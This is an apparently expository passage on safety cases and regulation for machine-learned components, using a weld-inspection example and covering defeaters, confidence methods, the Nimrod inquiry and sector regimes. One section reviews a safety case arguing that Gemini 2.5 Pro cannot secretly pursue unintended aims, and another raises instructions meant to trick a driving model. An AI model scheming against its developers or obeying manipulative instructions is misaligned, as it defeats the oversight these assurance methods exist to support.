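Engineers who have built one safety case can turn its structure into a pattern, a diagram with blanks for the details of the next system. AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learned components, provides a pattern for each of its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a model that detects stop signs from a car.

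| Stage | What developers have to show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's requirements come from the hazards of the whole system | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that is not there in under 1% |
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements capture those of the component | Score at least 0.90 on a standard measure, including in rain, fog and glare |
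| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that UK roads do not have, add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and the training method suit the task | Start from a model trained for a truck and record why |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Find how much fog makes it fail |
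| 6. Deployment | It still meets them in the real system | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

The second stage of the example has a weakness because the standard measure, mean average precision, combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score. A model with very few false detections might therefore reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show separately that a model with this score meets the original requirements. Using those requirements as the tests would be simpler.

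In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers choose the test data and include many difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but a dutyholder needs a second test, on representative data, to support any claim about how often the model fails in service.

Paterson and colleagues also state an assumption at the top of the argument, that the safety process for the whole system has given the component the right requirements. If the hazard analysis is incomplete, developers could complete all six stages and still have an unsafe system. AMLAS was applied to an AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer, and clinical use revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The AI could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so its developers had to go back to the hazard analysis.

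SACE, the companion method that Hawkins and colleagues updated in July 2026, covers the whole system. Its eight stages address the operating conditions, the hazardous scenarios, a safe operating concept, the safety requirements, the design, failures the design could introduce, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. SACE goes only as far as the requirements for each part of the system, and AMLAS then covers the parts that use machine learning.

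The most useful addition is probably the separate claim about operation outside the intended conditions. For the weld AI, the dutyholder would have to show how staff recognise a film of an unfamiliar steel, who reads it instead, and when the AI may resume. SACE does not help decide what "sufficiently safe" means, and it covers only work done before the system enters service.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to several systems, including a wildfire alarm and emergency braking for pedestrians, which shows that people can follow the method. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works, and one of the open questions they list is how to choose precise measures for safety requirements.

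### A driving system that takes instructions

New kinds of model need new safety case patterns. A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces driving actions from camera images and written instructions, so a passenger could tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two patterns for this hazard and applies them to SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator.

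One pattern is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, because "speed up" may be safe on an empty road and dangerous at a junction. The second pattern is needed because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues also had to extend the usual hazard analysis, which covers only dangerous events, to record what should happen after a safe instruction.

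This is early work with a single case study. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context is a simulator, so the argument would need much more evidence before it applied to real roads. The patterns do not yet cover ambiguous instructions or instructions designed to trick the model. The procedure for filling in the patterns involves searching the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest claims, but it has no explicit step for seeking evidence against them.

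### An argument for the welds

The top claim for the weld example is that no more than 1 defective weld per 1,000 enters service. Its context is a particular version of the model, the plant's own scanner, and steel between 10 and 40 mm thick. The strategy is to follow the defective welds through each inspection in turn and count how many remain. The figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence |
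|---|---|
| Welders make at most 20 defective welds per 1,000 | Two years of production records |
| The AI finds at least 90% of defective welds | A test on 61 new defects, of which it missed 2 |
| Radiographers re-read 10% of cleared films and spot at least 80% of the missed defects on them | Films with known defects, mixed into normal work |
| Ultrasound finds at least 54% of the defects that remain | A test on 20 specimens, of which it found 15 |
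| Every result reaches the right weld's record before release | An audit of records and a trial with deliberately swapped labels |

If all five claims are true, about 0.84 defective welds per 1,000 enter service, as calculated earlier from the cautious figure of 54% for ultrasound.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) advises developers to take account of other controls, and of people's tendency to rely too much on automation, when setting a component's requirements. For example, the dutyholder in the table can accept an AI that misses one defect in ten only because of the ultrasound, so anyone who later proposed dropping the ultrasound would have to re-examine the claim about the AI.

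### Attacking the argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim may be false, an undermining defeater a reason the evidence may be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater a reason the conclusion may not follow even from good evidence.

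An assessor might start with the claim about welders and find that one batch last winter had 40 defective welds per 1,000. This rebuts the claim. With twice as many defects, about 1.7 defective welds per 1,000 would have entered service. The dutyholder can't answer this by citing the two-year average of 20, because that average includes the bad batch. It could answer with a rule to hold a batch and inspect it further if the defect rate rises above 23 per 1,000, the most the other controls can handle. The dutyholder would also need evidence that staff can measure the rate quickly enough to hold the batch.

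An undermining doubt about the test of the AI is that radiographers may have chosen the 61 defects by looking at films, in which case the test contains no defects that are invisible on film. If 1 defect in 20 is invisible and the AI misses all of those, the test shows only that it finds at least about 86% of all defects, not 90%. Up to about 1.25 defective welds per 1,000 could then enter service, even if ultrasound works equally well on the invisible defects. Inspectors already use ultrasound on every weld the AI clears, so they could cut open the welds where ultrasound indicates a defect but the film shows nothing. Any real defects they found would show how common invisible defects are and should be added to the next test.

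The ultrasound result may be correct and still not support the claim. If engineers made the 20 specimens with smooth, flat gaps, ultrasound would detect those gaps more easily than the rough, irregular ones in real welds. To answer this undercutting doubt, the dutyholder would have to compare the specimens with real defects that the AI has missed, and test the ultrasound on as many of those defects as it can collect. The top claim fails if ultrasound finds fewer than about 46% of them.

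Some doubts turn out to be true but harmless. Suppose the radiographers can see that the AI cleared a film, and so spot only 20% of the defects it missed instead of 80%. The claim about re-reading is then false, but only about 0.89 defective welds per 1,000 enter service, which is still within the limit. The dutyholder should correct the claim and hide the AI's verdicts from them, but does not need to stop using the system.

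Assessors therefore need to know how much each doubt matters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for every doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible effect on the argument. The reason is especially important when someone dismisses a doubt, because a later reviewer may want to check whether that reason still holds. If the dutyholder dismissed the doubt about specimens because all its welds had smooth gaps, a new welding method would bring the doubt back.

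People who do not know where to start looking for faults can use *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which collects doubts from published safety cases and sorts them into types. The paper does not test whether the list helps users find more faults. A list could also make reviewers less curious about problems that are not on it.

### Judging confidence

An assessor eventually has to decide whether the whole argument is convincing enough for the decision it supports. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a method for this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

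*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) sets out four ways to assess the argument in an assurance case. Assessors check whether the top claim follows if all the lower ones are true, estimate how probable the claims are, challenge the argument with defeaters and counter-arguments, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. This standard is demanding for a learned component, where unknown faults nearly always remain, so the outcome depends heavily on which doubts assessors consider credible.

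Many other researchers have proposed ways to calculate a number for confidence in the top claim. This is attractive because a director could compare two safety cases, or see which part of an argument most needs work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, now offer such a method themselves, as an addition to the rest of Assurance 2.0. It uses simple rules of probability, including one that gives a lower limit when nobody knows how the claims depend on each other:

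confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − confidence in each lower claim).

If assessors are 95% confident in each of the five claims about welds, they can be at least 75% confident that all five are true. The figure is 77% if the claims are independent, and could be as high as 95% if the same circumstances would make all of them false. Assessors who are comfortable with every part of an argument may therefore have a one-in-four doubt about the whole, which they are unlikely to notice if they read one claim at a time.

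The same example shows the problems with relying on the number. If the dutyholder deleted the claim about records, the argument would be worse, but the lower limit would rise from 75% to 80% because the calculation includes only the claims that someone wrote down. The 95% figures are also judgements. One competent assessor could easily choose 90% and another 99%, which would give lower limits of 50% and 95% for the same evidence.

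In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) said they knew of little evidence that any method then available would give ordinary safety engineers trustworthy results. Proponents usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible, rather than running experiments or comparing results with past systems. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method avoids these counterexamples, but avoiding them does not show that engineers would put sensible numbers into the method.

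*Defeater Cards* warns that people can also manipulate a score. Suppose a company's score is the share of doubts it has answered, currently 6 out of 10. It could add ten trivial doubts, such as whether a film might be completely blank, answer them all and report 16 out of 20. The score would rise from 60% to 80%, with the four serious doubts still unanswered.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to safety cases for advanced AI models. It treats the resulting probabilities as more useful for comparisons than as absolute values, and leaves open whether they are worth the effort. In a study it cites, at most two of 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so there is little experience to draw on.

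Assessors can avoid some of these problems by putting numbers into claims that a test can support, such as "The AI finds at least 90% of defects, at 95% confidence." No one can test a statement like "We are 77% confident in this safety case" on a single plant.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case only the year before.

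Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left 40% of the hazards open and had not classified another 30%. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

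The safety case rated fuel leaks in the area of the fire as improbable, meaning that one aircraft might have one in the life of the fleet. The fleet's records showed about 40 fuel leaks a year. Anyone prepared to compare the claim with these records could have questioned the rating without any special technique.

Haddon-Cave's explanation fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is. Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to state the opposite claim and ask how well the evidence fits that too. For the weld test, an AI that finds 98% of defects would miss no more than 2 of 61 about 88% of the time, and one that finds only 90% would do so about 5% of the time. The result therefore clearly favours the 98% figure over the 90% one. Thirty years without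 a fire is much weaker evidence that a Nimrod had no dangerous fuel leaks, because most leaks do not reach anything hot enough to ignite them.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written by the people who operate the equipment. In its 2026 draft, ONR similarly wants the safety case to be owned by people with direct responsibility for safety and to cover weaknesses and uncertainty as well as strengths.

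### Whether safety cases improve safety

The Nimrod inquiry shows that a bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people, but it does not show whether good ones prevent accidents. Nancy Leveson advocates a different approach to safety, but she made a fair complaint in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or explained how to write one, without evaluating whether safety cases work.

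*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, sets out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. It draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Practitioners can describe how a safety case might help, for example by making engineers explain their assumptions, but their accounts can't establish how many accidents it prevents.

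It would be hard to find out whether safety cases reduce accidents. The UK required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. But the government also moved offshore safety to a new regulator and introduced other rules in the same period, so a fall in accidents could have several causes. A controlled trial would need many similar installations and would take a very long time, because major accidents are rare.

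A smaller experiment is more realistic. Researchers could plant known faults in designs, give some reviewers a structured safety case and others the same evidence without one, and count the faults each group finds. That would at least test whether the structure helps people notice mistakes. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, dutyholders should treat a safety case as a sensible way to organise and check their reasoning, without assuming that writing one has reduced the risk.

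### Engineering documents missing from an AI safety case

A safety case depends on other engineering documents. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case using the Assurance 2.0 method. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes which of the usual engineering documents the reviewers could not find.

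The most basic omission was a definition of the system. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software around it. Google DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. This is like a safety case for a weld that does not say whether the inspection includes radiographers and ultrasound.

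Google DeepMind had described three ways the model might cause harm, such as sabotaging code, but had not recorded them in a hazard log with causes, consequences and severity. It also had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident.

They also found no assessment of criticality, which is how serious a failure would be, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could stop it. Engineers normally use this to decide how strong the evidence has to be. Without it, and without a target for the risk, nobody could say whether the model's test results were good enough. The published case also did not link each test to a safety requirement or estimate the remaining risk.

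The conditions under which the case was valid were also vague. Google DeepMind said it should hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable point at which it would stop applying, even though a developer can add a great deal of capability in that time. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating which model version, uses and capability levels the case covers, and which events should lead to a new assessment.

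Some of these documents may exist inside the company. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to approve the model or published it only as research. Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method. But a reviewer could easily notice and verify the missing definitions without Assurance 2.0.

### Safety cases written with AI

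Language models can now draft much of a safety case, and researchers use them to suggest defeaters. In its 2026 draft, ONR expects the owner of a safety case to oversee any part that AI generates and make sure it is suitable for its purpose. The owner should also tell the reader where AI has had a "substantial influence" on the content or analysis. ONR does not define "substantial", so dutyholders will have to decide, for example, whether to mention an AI that only rewrites an engineer's paragraphs.

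The expectation is reasonable because fluent writing can make a weak argument hard to spot. An AI might write that all 61 test defects came from the plant when 20 came from a supplier, and the sentence would look like the correct ones around it. If readers know that AI wrote the passage, they can check it against the test records. The larger danger is that engineers who did not work out the argument themselves may be unable to defend it or notice when it stops being true.

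Using AI to look for doubts about a safety case is safer than using it to write the claims, provided people do not treat its list of doubts as complete. An engineer who checks a mistaken doubt loses some time, but a mistaken claim could put a defective weld into service.

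## What regulators in different sectors accept

A dutyholder with a finished safety case may still have to convince a regulator, and what the regulator asks for depends heavily on the sector. The table compares the main regimes as of late 2026.

| Sector | Who must be convinced before use | Safety case required? | Not covered or hard to justify | Learned systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, Great Britain | ONR, or the site's own reviewers for lesser changes | Yes | AI as the main protection against a serious accident | None in critical safety functions by April 2024 |
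| Cars, new UN rules | A national approval authority, where the country has one | Yes | Driver assistance, which has its own rules | Rules too new |
| Cars, US federal law | Nobody | No | Vehicles without the controls that the standards require | Driverless taxis in several cities |
| Aircraft, EU | The aviation agency, EASA | No, but a safety assessment is | Models that keep learning in service | EASA has published worked examples |
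| Medical devices, US | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except for most low-risk devices | Rarely | Unplanned changes to a model after sale | More than 1,200 devices |
| Medical devices, UK | A private "approved body", except for low-risk devices | Yes, for NHS software | Unplanned changes to a model after sale | Mainly software that reads scans |

### ONR's trials of AI

British nuclear law has no separate rules for AI. FP.4 and the ALARP duty apply to it as they do to any other equipment, and ONR has explored how they apply through trials it calls regulatory sandboxes. In these, regulators and companies work through a proposed system and a mock safety case before anyone seeks permission to use the system.

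The first trial, in 2023, covered two applications, which ONR and the Environment Agency describe in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. One AI would help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. The other would control robotic arms in a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material.

The participants concluded that nobody could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where its failure could have significant consequences, they advised dutyholders to assume a failure probability of 1 and show that the rest of the system would keep the failure from causing harm. For the glovebox, this meant a container strong enough to withstand any force that the arms could exert during a fault. They also recommended locking the algorithms, and thought that an AI that keeps learning in use could serve as an aid but was unlikely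 to be justifiable where safety depends on it.

Under this assumption, the dutyholder in the weld example would in effect need an inspection that was good enough without the AI. If the AI cleared all 20 defective welds per 1,000, re-reading 10% of the films would catch 1.6 of them and leave 18.4. Ultrasound would then have to find about 95% of those to meet the limit of 1, but the illustrative tests support a claim of only 54%.

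Participants in the 2025–26 trial, which included the real weld project, were less strict and discussed a numerical target for the AI of 90% detection at 95% confidence. The two positions are compatible if the target describes a test result and the safety case also relies on other controls, but ONR has not explained how much credit a dutyholder could take for passing the test.

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why either type of application in the later trial would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is far from approval, because an independent ONR team would assess any real application.

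### Sorting nuclear waste

The second application in the later trial was sorting nuclear waste. The decommissioning companies Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services brought this application to the discussions. They need to separate intermediate-level waste, which requires more protection, from low-level waste, which is cheaper to dispose of. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million, as well as keeping people away from the waste.

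Operators currently identify particular items by eye, and a gamma detector checks the items' radioactivity. ONR reports that this manual process has produced no misconsignments, which are items sent to the wrong category. Under the proposal, an AI would identify the items from images instead. It currently detects about 80% of them. A separate, non-AI gamma detector would then verify the radioactivity of the items the AI identified. The companies want to sort waste faster while keeping misconsignments at zero.

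The gamma check does nothing about items the AI misses, so the arrangement's safety depends on where those items go, which ONR does not specify. Suppose that 1,000 items include 50 pieces of intermediate-level waste, and that everything the AI fails to identify goes to the default destination.

| AI looks for | Default destination | Items missed at 80% detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-level items | Low-level disposal | 10 of 50 | 10 misconsignments that the gamma detector never checks |
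| Low-level items | Intermediate-level storage | 190 of 950 | Unnecessary storage costs, but little extra hazard |

An 80% detection rate is therefore unacceptable in the first arrangement but may be good enough in the second, where the gamma detector would also check any intermediate-level item that the AI had picked out by mistake. The first arrangement could become acceptable if the detector checked every item, including those the AI had ignored. The dutyholder would have to show that the detector could find the items the AI had missed, since some radioactive materials emit little gamma radiation and other waste can shield an item.

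The record of no misconsignments is also hard to interpret because ONR does not give the number of items sorted. If the companies had checked 3,000 items and found no errors, they could claim at 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. The companies want the AI to match the manual process, and they cannot show that it does without knowing the manual error rate.

ONR suggests starting such a system with strict controls, measuring both types of error, and relaxing any control that proves unnecessary. For waste sorting, people could re-examine everything the AI rejects for the first few months. Those checks would initially take up most of the time the AI saves, but they would produce the missing evidence.

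### What nuclear regulators agree on internationally

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. Uses are hardest to justify when a failure would be serious and nobody has time to check the output. The weld AI falls between the easiest and hardest uses to justify, because radiographers have time to check its output but would not look at most of the films it clears.

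The regulators warn that a seemingly harmless use of AI can affect safety. In their example, an AI analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which also shut down the reactor and put more demands on its safety systems. An analyst who asked only whether the AI was connected to those systems would miss this effect.

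The three regulators mainly advise using the simplest technology that does the job and limiting the AI with conventional equipment. They agree with the 2023 trial's finding that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Their document is neither a requirement nor guidance, and acceptance by one regulator does not oblige the others to accept.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran a similar exercise with regulators and technical organisations from seven countries, including France, Japan and South Korea. The participants built a hypothetical case for an AI that looks for anomalies in live power station data. According to the NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explanations of the AI's output would not be enough where the safety implications were high, and that dutyholders would still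 need defence in depth and good evidence about the data.

One use of AI that participants in an OECD NEA project considered was justifying running a plant closer to its operating limits. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that they wanted diverse and redundant barriers for this, such as a physics model or fixed rules to corroborate the AI's output. This is sensible, but if the physics model has to agree before the plant can move closer to a limit, the safety claim rests on the physics model.

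These exercises have produced consistent advice but little experience of real decisions. ONR wrote in April 2024 that no UK civil nuclear site had used AI for a critical safety or security function. In 2026 it still described only limited examples of AI in operation anywhere in the nuclear industry.

### Road vehicles

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must provide a safety management system and a safety case. They must also test the vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor them after they go into use. An earlier draft required the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

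The rules set no single score that a vehicle must reach, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). This is a large change for an industry used to standard crash and braking tests, and it makes the competence of whoever assesses the safety case much more important.

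A UN official told Xinhua that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States had endorsed the rules (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026), but endorsement does not make the rules apply in all those places. The UN adopted two versions. One is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it is due to start in January 2027 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). The other is for countries such as the United States, which must consider it in their own rule-making but can decide not to adopt it.

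Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles in Great Britain need government authorisation, and a named company is responsible for how each one drives. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case, but the Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements to regulations. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

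The British standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than the human average Waymo compares its cars with, so Waymo's crash statistics do not directly show that its cars would meet that standard. Nobody has yet measured how often careful and competent drivers crash, so companies and regulators will have to agree on an estimate or judge how the cars drive in particular situations.

Under US federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not whether driving software is safe, so Waymo needed no federal approval of its software. Some states add requirements. California, for instance, requires one permit to test driverless cars and another to deploy them.

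Companies can follow voluntary standards where regulations leave gaps. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous product and lists many topics the case should address, but sets no pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, sets out how to derive safety requirements for an AI component in a road vehicle, manage its data and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. Two companies could follow both documents and still claim very different levels of safety.

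### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer in the EU has to show EASA that its design complies with each applicable rule. The safety assessment sets how rare each failure must be, and the software standard DO-178C lists the objectives developers have to meet. The most critical software has 71 objectives, including tracing the code to its requirements. A neural network cannot meet some of these in any useful way, because nobody can trace a weight to a requirement.

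In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance". They have to define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them, record how they trained the model, and test whether it performs as well on new data as on the training data and stays stable when its inputs change slightly. These steps resemble those in AMLAS. EASA also wants evidence that the people using the system can understand its outputs well enough for their role.

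The guidance divides AI into three levels. AI assists a person at level 1, works in a team with a person at level 2, and acts with little or no human involvement at level 3. The 2024 edition covers only levels 1 and 2 and excludes models that continue to learn in service. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal guidance for the same two levels. Systems like Pai's, which warns pilots about No Entry signs, fit the guidance best because a missed warning counts as only a minor failure.

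SAE International and EUROCAE have developed a joint process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, so that developers can satisfy US and European authorities in the same way. It initially covers models that developers train beforehand and then leave unchanged. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which is not, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses.

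Very low failure rates remain hard to demonstrate by testing, even with better process evidence, so a manufacturer that wants to use a learned component in a critical function still needs a conventional system that can keep the aircraft safe without it.

### Medical devices

Regulators have approved far more learned components in medicine than in the other sectors. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and most of them help doctors read scans.

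Most of these devices reached the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This is quicker than proving safety from the beginning, but a weak comparison can affect later devices, because each new device can become the comparison for the next. The FDA rarely asks for a safety case, though it has recommended one for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body.

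In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the training data and how doctors will use the output, test the model on separate data, and report its performance for different groups of patients. The nuclear weld project, which has no films of sound welds, could not yet meet a comparable request.

The trial of IDx-DR is a good example of a complete test. IDx-DR looks for eye damage in people with diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after the trial, which had 900 patients at ten clinics. The company had set the pass marks in advance: the system had to detect disease in 85% of people who had it and correctly identify 82.5% of those who didn't. It achieved 87.4% and 89.5%.

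The AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease misses about one case in eight, which is worse than the weld AI's target. The FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the alternative was no examination. A nuclear dutyholder could not make this argument because it already inspects every weld.

In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which allows sale in the EU, for software that is an even closer parallel to the weld AI. It reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, but only when it is highly confident, and leaves the other images to people. A dutyholder could let an AI clear weld films without a person in the same way by setting a very low threshold for flagging defects, but it would have to prove that the cleared films showed sound welds.

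In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices, and approved bodies check the evidence for all but the lowest-risk ones. NHS standards add a requirement that the other rules lack. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of health software must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, which a qualified clinician must approve. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for the way it uses the software. Having both standards helps because a manufacturer may assume that a radiologist checks each result when a busy hospital actually relies on the software alone.

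### General standards for safety systems

Companies in sectors without their own standard often use IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels. A system that acts on demand should fail less than once in ten demands at the lowest level and less than once in 10,000 at the highest. A weld AI that misses one defect in ten would therefore fall just short of the lowest level on failure rate alone, and the standard also sets requirements for how developers build the system.

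The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly in a list of software techniques, which does not recommend using AI to correct faults at the three higher safety integrity levels. This is not a general ban on AI, though people sometimes cite it as one.

ISO and IEC began to fill the gap with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which developers can identify, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. A small decision tree could be in class I, while a large network that reads radiographs would be in class II or III, depending on how much an assessor trusted the available tests. The report also separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one, like the program that reduces turbine maintenance. It contains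 no requirements, but ISO and IEC are developing them in the TS 22440 series.

### Goal-setting and prescriptive rules

Many of these differences stem from a long-running dispute about how to write safety rules. A goal-setting rule states the required result and lets the dutyholder choose the evidence, while a prescriptive rule states what the dutyholder must do. For example, a goal-setting rule might require the risk from defective welds to be ALARP, and a prescriptive one might require every weld inspection system to find at least 59 of 61 defects in a standard test.

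Supporters of goal-setting argue that the people who run a plant know its hazards better than regulators do, and that a fixed rule may not suit a new technology. For example, regulators wrote US vehicle standards on the assumption that a human would drive, so manufacturers of cars without steering wheels or mirrors have needed exemptions or rule changes, whether or not the missing parts mattered for safety.

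Companies can also satisfy a prescribed test without achieving its purpose. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and to control emissions fully only during it. Developers of a learned component could unintentionally do something similar by repeatedly adjusting the model until it passed a test whose contents they knew.

The best argument for prescriptive rules is that everyone knows what evidence is enough. A small company can plan its costs, an inspector can check compliance quickly, and competitors have to meet the same standard. A dutyholder that chooses its own evidence may choose whatever makes its system look good. Under the prescriptive rule above, a dutyholder could not leave out inconvenient defects, as long as someone else chose the 61 defects.

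British experience offers evidence both for and against goal-setting regulation. Deaths at work have fallen by more than 80% since the goal-setting Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, but the decline of mining and heavy industry accounts for some of the fall. In nuclear power, where regulation is also goal-setting, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found in 2025 that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks justified and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, as ONR recounts in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). One likely reason is uncertainty about how much evidence is enough, which can add cost and delay, according to the government's *Ways of Working principles*.

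After the 2025–26 trial, ONR concluded that goal-setting regulation can accommodate AI better than rules-based regimes, where laws and standards need time to mature. This is plausible, but ONR enforces a goal-setting regime and was drawing on mock cases. The FDA, which defines routes to market and what each submission should contain, has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, while British nuclear sites had no AI in a critical safety function when ONR last reported on this. The comparison shows that flexible rules alone do not lead to approvals, but it is not a fair test of the two approaches, because a medical device can usually harm only one patient at a time and doctors check many of its results.

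The better approach depends largely on whether anyone knows which tests predict safety. Engineers know this for pressure vessels, where a prescribed pressure test saves everyone time, but not yet for most learned components. The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators work under different kinds of rules, but all three say they lack a method for quantifying how often an AI component fails, so their rules cannot yet prescribe one.

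Goal-setting regimes become more prescriptive as experience grows, because a dutyholder that follows established good practice seldom has to argue its case from the beginning. ONR published a policy in 2026 on how its inspectors use such practice, and Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that its sources range from approved codes to international standards. For AI, regulators could already prescribe a few largely undisputed requirements, such as measuring missed detections and false alarms on the same version of the model, using test data its developers have never seen. This rule would have exposed the lack of sound welds in the weld project's test before anyone trained a model.

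## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

Approval before deployment rests on evidence about a particular system working in particular conditions, and both the system and the conditions can change afterwards. For the weld AI, each change in the table could make a safety case that was correct at deployment wrong a year later.

| Change | Example | Claim that may become false |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The X-ray tube ages and films slowly become fainter | The AI finds 90% of defects |
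| New operating conditions | The plant starts to weld steel 50 mm thick | Any claim tested only up to 40 mm |
| Changed equipment | A new scanner sharpens images automatically | The AI finds 90% of defects |
| Retraining | The supplier adds films and trains the model again | The AI finds 90% of defects |
| New working habits | Radiographers look at the AI's verdict before they re-read a film | Radiographers spot 80% of missed defects |

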